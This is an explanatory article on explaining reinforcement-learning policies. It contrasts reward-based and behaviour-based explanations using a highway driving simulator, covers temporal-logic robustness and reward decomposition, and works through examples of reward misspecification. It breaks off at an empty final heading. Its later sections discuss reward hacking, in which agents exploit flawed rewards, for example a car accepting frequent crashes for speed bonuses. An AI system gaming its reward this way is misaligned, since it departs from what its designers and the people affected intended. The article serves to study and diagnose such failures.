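# Explaining reinforcement-learning policies from behaviour or from reward

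## What is being explained when a learned policy is explained?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make decisions that earn a high numerical reward. Engineers use it to train programs that control robots, drive simulated cars, and play board and video games. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, stored as a long list of numbers from which a person can't read the reasons for an action. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) try to supply those reasons.

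Researchers look for the reasons for a policy's actions either in the reward, which the designers wrote and which training pushed the policy towards, or in behaviour, which is what the policy does, or would do, in particular situations. The two can yield different reasons for the same action, because designers sometimes write a bad reward, and because an agent trained on a good one may still learn something else. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* that developers want explanations to show why an agent fails, users want to know whether they can trust it, and regulators want accountability.

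### A car on a four-lane highway

The driving simulation in *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) contains all the parts that such explanations draw on. It is a faster version of HighwayEnv, a simulator that many reinforcement-learning researchers use. The agent controls one car on a four-lane highway with fifty other vehicles ahead. At each step it picks one of five actions: LEFT, RIGHT, FASTER, SLOWER or IDLE. The choice changes the car's target lane or its target speed (20, 25 or 30 metres per second), and simple controllers turn the target into steering and acceleration. In HighwayEnv, the car makes one decision a second and a drive lasts 40 seconds, according to the *Highway* page of Farama's official documentation. The other vehicles follow fixed formulas for keeping their distance and changing lanes, so the agent is the only learner.

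The state is the whole situation at a given moment, including the position and speed of every vehicle. The agent sees only part of the state, called the observation, which contains five numbers for its own car and five for each of the four closest vehicles ahead. These numbers record whether the vehicle is present, its position along and across the road, and how fast it moves in each direction. The policy turns the 25 numbers into a probability for each of the five actions. If a slow truck is close ahead, the policy might give 70 percent to SLOWER and 20 percent to LEFT, and divide the remaining 10 percent among the other three. A run, or trajectory, is the ordered record of states, actions and rewards from one drive, which ends early if there is a collision.

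At every step the simulator pays out a reward:

reward = −1 × (collision) + 0.4 × (normalised speed) + 0.1 × (normalised lane)

The collision term is 1 in a crash and 0 otherwise. Normalised speed is 0 at 20 m/s or below, rises linearly to 1 at 30 m/s, and stays at 1 above that. Normalised lane runs from 0 in the leftmost lane to 1 in the rightmost. A car doing 25 m/s in the rightmost lane therefore receives a reward of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3 per step. At 30 m/s in the same lane it receives 0.5, or −0.5 if it crashes. This formula is the specified reward, which is everything the designers wrote down about what they wanted the car to do.

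Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a run with later rewards counted for less. The return from the first step is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The project page of the new simulator, *HighJax*, gives a default γ of 0.95, so a reward 14 steps away counts for about half. A car that holds 30 m/s in the right lane for 40 steps then collects a return of about 8.7. One that crashes on its first step at the same speed gets −0.5, and its run ends. The collision penalty accounts for 1 point of the 9.2-point difference, and the rest is the reward the car would have earned by continuing to drive. Late in a run, a crash loses less future reward, so the penalty makes up a larger share of the difference.

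An agent cannot observe its return in advance, so many agents learn to predict it. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards. A Q-value is the expected return if the agent takes a particular action in that state and follows its policy afterwards. With the truck ahead, an agent might predict a Q-value of 6.4 for SLOWER and 5.9 for FASTER. Predictions of state values and Q-values are both called value estimates, and they can be wrong because the agent learns them from experience.

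### What the reward does during training, and after it

The highway agent trains with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm. The agent drives a batch of runs, and for each action the algorithm calculates the advantage, which is the return that followed minus the return that the value estimate predicted. The algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions that did better than predicted become more likely in similar situations and those that did worse become less likely. The agent drives the next batch with the updated policy.

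The reward affects the policy only through these adjustments. It is not among the 25 numbers the policy takes as input, and nothing in the procedure writes its formula into the network. An engineer could delete the reward from the program after training and the car would drive exactly as before.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI-safety researcher Alex Turner goes further and argues that training on reward gives little reason to expect a "reward optimizer". Turner uses that term only for an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Training reinforces whatever goes along with reward just as much as the pursuit of reward itself. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to agents trained with policy-gradient methods such as PPO, and the highway agent is one of them.

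The link between reward and policy is tighter for some older algorithms that keep a table with an entry for every state. Mathematicians have proved that under certain conditions these algorithms converge on the best possible policy for the reward. Turner replies, without experimental evidence, that the conditions fail in realistic tasks, since an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. One researcher who commented on the essay agreed that learned policies are probably not pure optimisers of anything, but doubted the particular departures from reward that Turner describes. To explain a policy, we need only the weaker, mechanical point that the reward helped shape it, and we still have to check in each case whether the reward also describes what the finished policy does.

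### Target and source

In 1965, the philosopher Carl Hempel distinguished between what needs explaining and the information that explains it. Rachum and colleagues call these the explanation target and the explanation source. If a passenger asks why the car braked at step 82, the braking is the target. The source could be the penalty for collisions, the agent's predictions for each action, or what the car did on other occasions when a truck was that close.

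People easily confuse the source of an explanation with its target, because the same thing can be either. Rishav and colleagues, whose work the BXRL paper discusses, sort recorded driving or game play into recurring patterns and then explain a single action by the pattern it belongs to. Behaviour is their source and the action is their target. Explaining why the pattern exists at all would make behaviour the target, and their method does not do this.

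The target of an explanation also includes an unstated alternative. Research on how people explain things to one another has found that "why this?" usually means "why this rather than that?" If the passenger wonders why the car braked rather than holding its speed, the truck ahead is a good answer. But the truck doesn't explain why the car braked rather than changing lane. The reason for that may be a second vehicle in the lane to the left.

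For any of these targets there are four main sources, and they lie at increasing distances from the designers' intentions.

The specified reward is the most readily available basis for an explanation. The formula alone lets us say that the car keeps right because being in the right lane adds as much as 0.1 to the reward at each step. This explanation is convenient because nobody needs to watch the car to give it, but for the same reason it is weak, since it applies equally to every agent trained on that formula, including the ones that drive badly.

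Value estimates belong to one particular agent. Reward decomposition splits them by the terms of the reward, so a developer can see how much of the prediction for SLOWER comes from avoiding a collision and how much from speed. How directly the estimates affect the action depends on the type of agent. Some agents use them to choose, taking the action with the highest Q-value. In PPO, the policy and the value estimate are separate learned functions, which *HighJax* trains at different rates, and the estimate is not used for driving once training ends.

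The policy's outputs are a source that does not refer to reward. Anyone with access to the network can feed it a real or invented observation and read off the five action probabilities. In *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas (2023) stress two advantages of using these probabilities. They show when an agent has no strong preference between actions, and they are available for states that no recorded run has visited.

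Recorded runs show what a policy did without requiring access to its inner workings, but they are only a sample of its behaviour. Yuasa and colleagues warn that an explanation inferred from runs depends heavily on how the runs were generated. For example, a hundred drives in light traffic show little about how a driving policy behaves in dense traffic.

An explanation is reward-based if it draws on the specified reward or value estimates, and behaviour-based if it draws on action probabilities or recorded runs. Some methods use both kinds of source. HIGHLIGHTS, for example, shows people only behaviour, in short video clips of an agent's most important moments, but it selects those moments by the gaps between Q-values.

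### What researchers have tried to explain

Rachum and colleagues pooled the methods from three earlier surveys and sorted them by the question each method answers, to see what the field has tried to explain.

| Target | The question, put to the highway agent | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Why did the car brake at step 82 of this run? | 105 |
| Trajectory | Which moments of this run decided how it ended? | 11 |
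| Policy | How does the car make decisions in general? | 192 |
| Objective | What is the car trying to achieve? | 3 |
| Learning | Why did training produce this policy? | 17 |

Nine in ten of the papers explain either a single action or the whole policy. A typical explanation of an action is a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that drove the decision. VIPER explains a whole policy by condensing it into a decision tree that a person can read.

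Part of the imbalance in these numbers comes from how the surveys chose their categories, since objectives, trajectories and learning each have a category in only one of the three surveys. One of them, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), covers more than 250 papers and classifies each by its target and by how it produces the explanation. The pooled count also leaves out work whose main purpose is to build trust, verify safety or summarise a policy, which excludes a good deal of research on behaviour. Some papers don't state their target, so some of the classification is a matter of interpretation.

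Even so, there is a gap between the two large groups in the count. Suppose that the car follows other vehicles too closely, on many drives and in many places. An explanation of one action may apply only to that moment, while an explanation of the whole policy also covers everything else the car does. Rachum and colleagues found no method in the surveys that lets a user specify a recurring behaviour and get an explanation of it. They propose describing such a behaviour with a behaviour measure, a function that scores how strongly a policy shows it.

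### Temporal logic

"Driving too closely" describes a pattern over time, but it doesn't specify how close or for how long. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating such details precisely. Amir Pnueli introduced the best known of them, linear temporal logic (LTL), to computer science in 1977. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys its uses in robotics and describes its parts.

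The smallest part of a temporal-logic formula is a predicate, a statement that is true or false at each moment, such as "the gap to the car ahead is more than 5 m". The words "not", "and", "or" and "implies" combine predicates as in ordinary logic. Temporal operators specify when a statement must hold. G, for "globally", means always, so G(gap > 5) is true if the gap exceeds 5 m at every moment from now on. F, for "finally", means eventually, so F(speed ≥ 28) is true if the car reaches 28 m/s at least once. Another operator refers to the next moment, and "until" requires one statement to hold up to the time when another becomes true.

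Operators can be nested. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must keep returning to a room in an office building. The formula GF(in the room) means that at every moment, another visit is still to come. F(in the room) would require only one visit.

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic published in 2004, adapts the language to continuous quantities such as speed. Its predicates compare a measurement with a threshold, and its operators can have a time window. For example, G with the subscript [0, 10] means "throughout the first ten seconds" when time is measured in seconds. A weighted version, wSTL, adds numbers for how much each part of a formula matters.

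True and false are coarse verdicts. A car that keeps 5.1 m away and a car that keeps 40 m away both satisfy G(gap > 5). Robustness is a number for how far a run satisfies or violates a formula, and the rules that Yuasa and colleagues set out for it are short:

- A predicate scores its margin. For "gap > 5" that is the gap minus 5.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" the larger.
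- G takes the smallest score over all the moments of the run, F the largest.

In an example highway run, the car ahead is 12, 6 and 9 m away at three moments. The margins over 5 m are 7, 1 and 4, so the rule "always more than 5 m" scores min(7, 1, 4) = 1. The speeds at those moments are 24, 27 and 30 m/s. The margins over 28 m/s are −4, −1 and 2, so the rule "eventually at least 28 m/s" scores max(−4, −1, 2) = 2. Joining the two rules with "and" gives a score of min(1, 2) = 1.

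Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) explain in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* that a positive result means the run satisfies the formula and a negative one means it violates it. If the middle gap had been 4 m, the whole formula would have scored −1, however fast the car went later. Using the minimum and maximum also discards information. Gaps of 6, 6 and 6 m score the same as gaps of 12, 6 and 9 m, because only the smallest gap counts.

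Under the specified reward, the same three moments earn 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5 in the rightmost lane, for a return of about 1.07 with γ at 0.95. The gaps do not affect this return. If they had been 2, 1 and 2 m and the car had avoided a crash, the return would still be 1.07, but the robustness of "always more than 5 m" would fall from 1 to −4. The designers of the original simulator left distance out of the reward on purpose. Farama's *Rewards*, another page of the documentation, explains that they want sensible driving to emerge from a simple reward, and that keeping a safe distance should be optimal because the car in front may brake at any time. A rule about distance can therefore describe something true of the agent that is not in its reward, or show that the agent did not learn the caution its designers hoped for.

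One step in the worked example is questionable, because taking the smaller of 1 and 2 compared 1 metre with 2 metres per second. If an engineer records the gaps in centimetres, the distance rule scores 100, the speed rule still scores 2, and the combined result becomes 2. Speed now determines the score instead of distance, although the car drove the same way. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, note that a robustness value computed across different units has no direct physical meaning, and that the standard definition for STL has the same flaw. Changing the units doesn't change the sign of the score, which still shows whether a run obeyed the rule, but it can change comparisons of how well two runs obeyed it.

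The flaw causes problems for engineers who search for failures by minimising robustness. Zhang and colleagues consider the rule that a car's speed must exceed 20 whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute. Engine margins run into the thousands and speed margins into the tens, so one can hide the other completely. The researchers leave the margins unchanged and use a learning algorithm to choose which part of the rule to target. In their experiments, changing the units then made almost no difference.

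Other methods normalise. Chalupa and colleagues suggest dividing each quantity by its known operating range. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) rescales a result by the range of whichever part of the formula determined it. In one of its examples, the speed margin ranges from −70 to 50 and the engine margin from −2,700 to 2,100. The highway reward already normalises speed and lane to a scale from 0 to 1 before weighting them. Someone still has to choose the ranges, and the choice affects the result. With a range of 10 m/s for speed and 50 m for the gap, the two rules in the worked example score 0.2 and 0.02, so the gap decides the result. If the range for the gap is 5 m, both score 0.2.

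## What does an explanation drawn from the reward say?

Suppose the highway car pulls out to the left from behind a slow truck. A single Q-value per action shows that the agent expects more reward from LEFT than from IDLE, but not whether the extra reward comes from driving faster or from a lower risk of crashing. Reward decomposition keeps the terms of the reward separate during training so a developer can tell. Earlier researchers had split rewards to make agents learn faster. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) used the split to explain the choices of agents that pick the action with the highest Q-value.

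### One estimate for each part

The designers divide the reward into named parts that add up to the original. The highway reward already has three: collision, speed and lane. At every step the simulator gives the agent three numbers instead of their sum, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each. Its collision estimate for LEFT, for instance, is the discounted total of collision penalties it expects if it goes left now and follows its policy afterwards. Because a return is a sum, the estimates add up to the ordinary Q-value:

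Q-value of an action = collision estimate + speed estimate + lane estimate

The names of the parts can be misleading, because a small collision estimate doesn't mean that a crash loses the agent few points. The highway car loses 9.2 points by crashing on its first step, but a decomposition puts only 1 of them under collision. About 6.6 go under speed and 1.6 under lane, since a wrecked car earns nothing more from either. The parts also cover only what the designers put in the formula. If the car keeps a long gap to the truck, no estimate is named "distance", and the reader has to guess how the gap affects the estimates for collision, speed and lane.

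### Why this action rather than that one

To explain why an agent prefers one action to another, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract the estimates for the second action from those for the first, part by part. They call the result a reward-difference explanation. The numbers in this example are invented, for a car that moves left to overtake:

| Part of the reward | Change lane | Stay | Difference |
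|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | −0.40 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Speed | 5.10 | 4.60 | +0.50 |
| Lane | 0.90 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| Total | 5.60 | 5.45 | +0.15 |

The agent changes lane because this raises its expected reward by 0.15 in total. Speed adds 0.50, while a higher risk of collision subtracts 0.25 and leaving the right-hand lane subtracts 0.10.

A reward with many parts produces a long list of differences. The reward for Dota 2, a team video game, has more than ten parts. To shorten the list, the researchers define a minimal sufficient explanation, which has two halves. The first is the smallest set of advantages whose sum is greater than the sum of all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages add up to 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35, and speed alone, at 0.50, exceeds that. A program can find the set by adding advantages from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds that of the disadvantages.

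The second half shows why the explanation needs every advantage in the first. It is the smallest set of disadvantages that exceeds the sum of the chosen advantages once the smallest advantage is left out. Speed is the only advantage here, so leaving it out makes the sum zero, and a single disadvantage is enough to exceed it. The rule picks the larger one, collision. The short explanation is that the gain in speed outweighs the added risk of a crash, and it omits the lane term.

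Sometimes the method doesn't shorten the explanation. Suppose the designers add a term for comfort, and the advantage of 0.50 now consists of 0.30 for speed and 0.20 for comfort. Speed alone no longer exceeds the disadvantage of 0.35, so the first half of the explanation needs both terms. The second half must then exceed the 0.30 that remains without comfort. Collision, at 0.25, is too small by itself, so the second half needs lane as well, and the explanation includes every term in the full list.

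Lunar Lander is a simple game in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. The game gives 100 points for a safe landing and deducts 100 for a crash. It also deducts points for using fuel and gives shaping rewards, extra rewards meant to guide learning, for behaviour such as slowing down and getting closer to the pad. Near the pad, speed and distance to the pad dominated the minimal explanation for firing the main engine. This surprised the method's inventors, who had expected the danger of crashing to matter most there. The landing and crash terms mattered little, there or at most other moments. The agent still landed safely, but someone who had read only the formula would probably have explained its choices by the two 100-point terms.

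Splitting the estimates also exposed an error that nobody would have noticed in a single combined Q-value. One agent predicted large positive totals for parts of the reward that can only be negative, such as the penalty for high speed. The researchers traced this to the algorithm that adjusts the network, which produced small positive values early on. Later updates used those values as targets and amplified them.

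### Parts that fit the policy

Each estimate should describe what will happen under the policy the agent follows, but some training rules don't ensure this. One earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), trains each estimate as though the agent will choose all later actions to maximize that part of the reward alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it in a grid world with gold bars worth 10 points and a treasure worth 15, where reaching the treasure ends the game. The HRA agent got stuck directly below the treasure, walking into a wall until the game ran out.

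The decomposition showed that the estimate for gold was based on the agent collecting gold after bumping into the wall, while the estimate for treasure was based on it fetching the treasure. The sum counted both, so it was higher than the value of the correct move, which ends the game with the treasure alone.

The researchers' alternative finds the action with the highest total, then updates every part as if the agent will take that action next. They proved that each part converges on its correct value for the best policy if the agent keeps its estimates in a table and training updates every state-action pair infinitely often. A version with neural networks has no such guarantee, although its estimates in the grid world came very close to the exact values.

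### When the reward arrives

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* counts ten works that explain an action by the rewards the agent expects, many of them through decomposition, and sixteen that do so by the states it expects. A decomposition by type still adds up everything from the next second to the end of the run. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, show what this hides with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. The two numbers are close, but the rewards behind them arrive quite differently:

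- Up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26
- Down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

Temporal reward decomposition trains the agent's network to list the discounted reward the agent expects at each of the next N steps, with one last entry for everything later. The entries add up to the ordinary Q-value, but nobody can recover the list from a Q-value. In the example, the drone goes down because the same four points start to arrive sooner.

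Towers and colleagues retrained existing agents for Atari video games to predict rewards up to 40 steps ahead. In Space Invaders, where the player shoots at rows of aliens, the agent predicted a reward every eight or nine steps. It predicted the first two confidently, at steps 6 and 15, but spread its prediction of the fourth over steps 30 to 40. In the submarine game Seaquest, they compared firing now with waiting. Waiting slightly delayed the predicted reward and did not change the predictions after it, which suggests that the agent would have fired a moment later.

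The explanations describe the retrained agents, since the originals don't produce the lists. In Breakout, one retrained agent scored 399.0 on average against 386.9 for the original, and their Q-values were similar. That makes it a reasonable stand-in, but it may still choose a different action in a particular state. Towers's doctoral thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (2025), adds a language model that summarises the predicted rewards for people without technical training.

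Temporal policy decomposition explains a finished policy without changing the agent. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) train a separate program, called an explainer, to predict the rewards or events, such as refuelling stops, that the policy will produce at each future step. The explainer learns the expected total up to each step, then subtracts consecutive totals to get the expected amount for each step.

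Their example is a simulated taxi that earns 10 points for picking up a passenger and 20 for delivering them, and loses 100 if it runs out of fuel. One move in ten fails because of traffic but still burns fuel. When the taxi starts with 10 units of fuel, the explainer predicts a pickup at step 4 or 5 and a delivery at step 9 or 10. When it starts in the same place with 9 units, it will most likely refuel between steps 4 and 12 and pick up the passenger at step 18 or later. These predictions show how one unit of fuel changes the plan, whereas the two Q-values would have shown only that one situation was worth less than the other.

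The method also compares actions. In another state, the policy moves south, and the explainer predicts a quick pickup but roughly an even chance of running out of fuel around step 6. If the taxi moved east, it would refuel first. South still has the higher expected return because the eastern route is longer and carries a comparable risk. An owner can learn about the reward as well as the taxi from this comparison, and could raise the penalty for an empty tank if they dislike those odds.

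### Explaining the reward function itself

A person may want to understand the reward function before asking about any action. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah consider a robot that tries to infer what a person wants so that it can help. A person who can see where the robot's version of the reward is wrong can correct it with fewer lessons.

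Many reward functions are weighted sums of features, so the most direct explanation is a list of the weights. The list is exact, but readers also need to know how each feature is scaled. For example, the highway car's reward gives speed a weight of 0.4, and speeds from 20 to 30 metres per second are scaled from 0 to 1, so the weight comes to 0.04 for each metre per second in that range. The list also becomes hard to understand as the number of features grows, although *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found direct information effective for both simple and complex rewards.

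Abstraction shortens the list by grouping features or situations. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, automate the grouping by looking for the groups that maximise

informativeness − β × complexity

Informativeness is how much the groups reveal about the reward, and complexity is how much detail they retain about the original features. Both are measured in bits. Raising β increases the penalty on complexity, so the method merges situations that earn similar rewards. On the highway, a high β might leave only "crashed" and "still driving", while a lower β might also separate slow driving from fast. Someone who uses a simpler explanation to predict the reward will make larger errors.

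Other researchers explain a reward by demonstrating the best behaviour under it from various starting situations. These demonstrations show what an ideal agent would do, but readers can easily mistake them for a record of the trained agent, which may fall short of the ideal or do something else.

Some reward functions have no weights that a person could read. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations, in place of a formula written by designers, and that reward is often a neural network. *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions* (Wehner, 2023) explains such a network by showing pairs of runs. In one illustration, a car that drives straight ahead scores +4, and the same drive with a swerve towards the next lane scores +2. The first score alone means little to a reader, but the pair suggests that the reward discourages swerving or getting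 close to the other lane. Further pairs could help to decide which.

Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, generate the pairs of runs automatically. Both runs start in the same state, and the program reports the average reward of each. It searches for short, plausible alternatives that differ clearly in reward but little in what happens, and that don't repeat earlier examples. It also gives priority to branching off at moments when the policy strongly favours some actions over others.

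The researchers tested the pairs in a simulated burning building, where the agent rescues people and fights the fire. Instead of using human readers, they trained a neural network on the pairs to predict the average reward of new runs. Its predictions improved but remained imperfect. The test measures how much information the pairs contain, but a person might learn less from them, or learn something different.

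### The designers' request and the agent's predictions

The specified reward shows what the designers asked for, whichever agent trains on it, while value estimates show what one particular agent predicts. The lander's estimates, for example, turned out to depend on the shaping terms. Such predictions are reasons for an agent's action only if the agent uses them to choose it.

Deep Q-networks, the kind of agent that Towers and colleagues retrained, compute a Q-value for every action and, apart from occasional random moves, take the action with the highest value. For such an agent, a table like the one for the lane change shows the comparison that decided the action.

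The highway agent works differently, because PPO keeps the policy, or actor, separate from the value estimate, or critic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the critic "a learned measuring instrument". A wrong estimate can push the actor in the wrong direction during training, but the finished car drives without the critic. The usual PPO critic also gives one value for the whole state, not one for each action. To fill in the lane-change table for this car, a developer would have to train extra estimates on the finished policy, much as Ruggeri and colleagues do. The table would then forecast what follows from each action. A passenger might find it accurate and useful, but it would not show how the car chose its action, because the car drives without those estimates.

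The two functions can even need different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example in which the ideal internal summary for predicting value doesn't contain enough information to choose the best action. Something similar could happen on the highway. A car with a free lane only on its left and one with a free lane only on its right may have equally good prospects, so a critic could treat the two situations as one. The actor has to tell them apart to avoid steering into another vehicle.

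A developer can at least check whether the policy disagrees with the critic's estimates. If the policy gives LEFT a probability of 70 percent while the estimates favour IDLE, the estimates are not the reason for LEFT. Agreement is weaker evidence, because training pushes the policy towards actions that the critic rated highly. The two will often match even though the finished policy does not compare values.

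When an agent chooses by its estimates, an error in them is part of the true explanation. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, trained such an agent to play a small strategy game. The finished agent never seemed to attack friendly units unless it had no other option, yet its estimates for many attacks on enemies included a large penalty for harming friends. It had learned these values while exploring with random moves, some of which hit its own side. The estimates were a poor forecast, but they were the numbers the agent was adding up. If they had come from a separate critic or explainer, the same error would only mislead the reader.

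Estimates are least reliable where the agent has little experience. Answering "why not that action?" depends on such estimates, because a trained agent seldom takes the action it rejects. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore insist on plenty of exploration during training. Ruggeri and colleagues train their explainers on data from a policy that explores more than the one they want to explain. Their mean squared errors were all below 0.001, but the largest single errors were much greater, reaching about 0.78 for the probability that the taxi would be moving at a given step. The researchers could detect such errors because the taxi environment is small enough to compute the exact answers. For a highway with fifty other vehicles, or a road unlike any in training, a developer would have to run the policy and see what it does.

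## How can an agent that maximises its reward do what nobody wanted?

Training may have worked very well even if the highway car crashes on drive after drive, though a developer watching it might conclude that training failed. Reward misspecification means that the behaviour that scores best under the specified reward is not the behaviour the designers wanted. When an agent exploits such a flaw, researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) complain in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that these terms "implicitly and unfairly blame the agent" for correctly optimising a bad formula. The reward explains such behaviour only to someone who works out what the formula adds up to over a whole run.

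### What a crash costs on the highway

In the highway reward, safety appears to come first. A crash subtracts 1 point, while a car can earn at most 0.4 for speed and 0.1 for its lane in any one step. To total these rewards over a drive, assume that the car stays in the right-hand lane, that the drive lasts 40 steps unless the car crashes, and that rewards are not discounted.

A car that crawls along at 20 m/s and never crashes earns 0.1 a step, or 4.0 in all. A car at 30 m/s earns 0.5 a step. If it has a 5 percent chance of crashing at each step, every step it reaches is worth 0.5 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.45 on average. It reaches the first step for certain, the second with probability 0.95, and so on, so the expected number of steps is

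1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95³⁹ ≈ 17.4

and the expected return is 0.45 × 17.4, or about 7.8. The chance of getting through all 40 steps is 0.95⁴⁰, about 13 percent. The fast car therefore crashes on 87 percent of its drives and still earns almost twice as much as the car that never crashes.

| Way of driving | Expected return | Drives that end in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s, no crashes | 4.0 | 0% |
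| 30 m/s, 5% risk per step | 7.8 | 87% |
| 25 m/s, no crashes | 12.0 | 0% |
| 30 m/s, 2% risk per step | 13.3 | 55% |

Driving fast and never crashing still earns the most, at 20. But if a car can't do that, the formula favours a good deal of crashing, because the penalty equals only two and a half steps of the top speed bonus. The designers would have to raise the penalty from 1 to about 5.4 before crawling earned as much as the car with the 5 percent risk. Discounting doesn't fix this either. At the simulator's default discount factor of 0.95, the first two returns in the table become 1.7 and 4.5.

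Rachum and colleagues report a similar result from a real training run. In the first million steps, the car learned to slow down and keep right, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By four million steps, it kept right more often and its survival rate had reached 0.85. Then it learned to speed up, and it collided more. Their explanation is that the extra return from speed outweighed the loss from collisions. This accounts for faster, riskier driving but not for every crash, since steering straight into another vehicle still lowers the car's return.

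### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, and wrote to the researchers behind ten of them for the full details. They devised eight checks that a designer can run on a reward without retraining an agent on it. Failing any of the first four reveals a flaw, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

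| Check | Question | Finding or example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward hint at how to drive, instead of measuring results? | 13 of 19 papers clearly did so, for example by penalising lane changes |
| Preference order | Do people and the reward rank two runs the same way? | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | How often may the car crash before it would be better not to drive? | All 9 rewards tolerated more crashes than a drunk teenager has |
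| Loopholes | Does the reward encourage a bad habit seen in trained agents? | A racing car stuck to the middle of the track |
| Missing attributes | Does the formula leave out something people care about? | Passenger comfort |
| Redundant attributes | Does it count one result twice? | A collision penalty and a repair bill both cover damage to the car |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until the agent behaved? | All 8 teams that described their process |
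| Incomplete description | Does the paper give the reward, discount factor, ending conditions and step length? | Only 1 of 10 did |

For the preference check, the researchers compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nearly anyone would prefer the parked car, yet seven of the nine rewards they could calculate gave the car that crashed a higher total. The highway reward has a similar fault. A car that crashes on its twentieth step at full speed collects 9.0, more than double what the crawling car gets for arriving safely.

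The check on risk tolerance finds the crash rate at which a reward makes driving and staying parked equally good. Suppose a reward gives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −90 for a crash halfway. Nine successes then cancel one crash. If a trip is 10 km long, the break-even rate is one crash every 95 km, counting the half trip before the crash. Knox and colleagues compared break-even rates like this one with estimated crash rates for American drivers. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving would score better than staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was written for a racing video game, so road-safety standards don't apply to it.

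Lenient penalties have a practical advantage, because an agent that drives badly at first may learn from a harsh penalty never to move, and then it gets no practice. The researchers reply that designers can start with a better policy, or keep the penalty low early in training and raise it to its proper level as the driving improves. Some kinds of shaping are proven to leave the best policies unchanged, but none of the eight shaped rewards that the researchers studied closely had this guarantee.

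Checking a reward function takes work. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports finding no other framework for validating driving rewards, and describes searching for unintended incentives by hand as impractical in a task as complex as driving. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses the comparison of preferences to measure how closely a reward's ranking agrees with a person's. The measure can mislead if the person's stated preferences don't match what they believe.

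### Why designers write bad rewards

Designing rewards by trial and error is common outside driving too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, 92 percent of whom had designed their latest reward this way. They then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, write a reward for a small game called Hungry Thirsty.

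In this game, food lies in one corner of a grid and water in another. The agent's true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. Participants had to choose four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. One of them chose these:

- hungry and thirsty: −1.0
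- hungry only: 0.3
- thirsty only: −0.35
- neither: 1.0

Each number is sensible for the situation it applies to, but the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. The agent earns 0.3 a step there while hungry, and if it left for the food, it might become thirsty on the way and start losing 1.0 a step.

Fifty-three percent of the participants wrote rewards that failed to encode the task in at least one layout of the grid. When writing them, 83 percent had graded the four situations from best to worst, and only 30 percent mentioned that rewards accumulate. Readers of the highway formula make the same mistake if they conclude that the car will avoid crashes above all because a crash has the worst number.

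The participants also tended to fit their rewards to one learning algorithm. Twenty-two of them tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had already tried another reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, the same reward led to an average of 232,055 well-fed steps over 5,000 training runs with one algorithm and 107 with another, so the formula alone can't explain the difference. Booth and colleagues studied only one small game, whose true score they knew, but designers of real systems often have no such score to check against.

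### What a stronger agent does with the same reward

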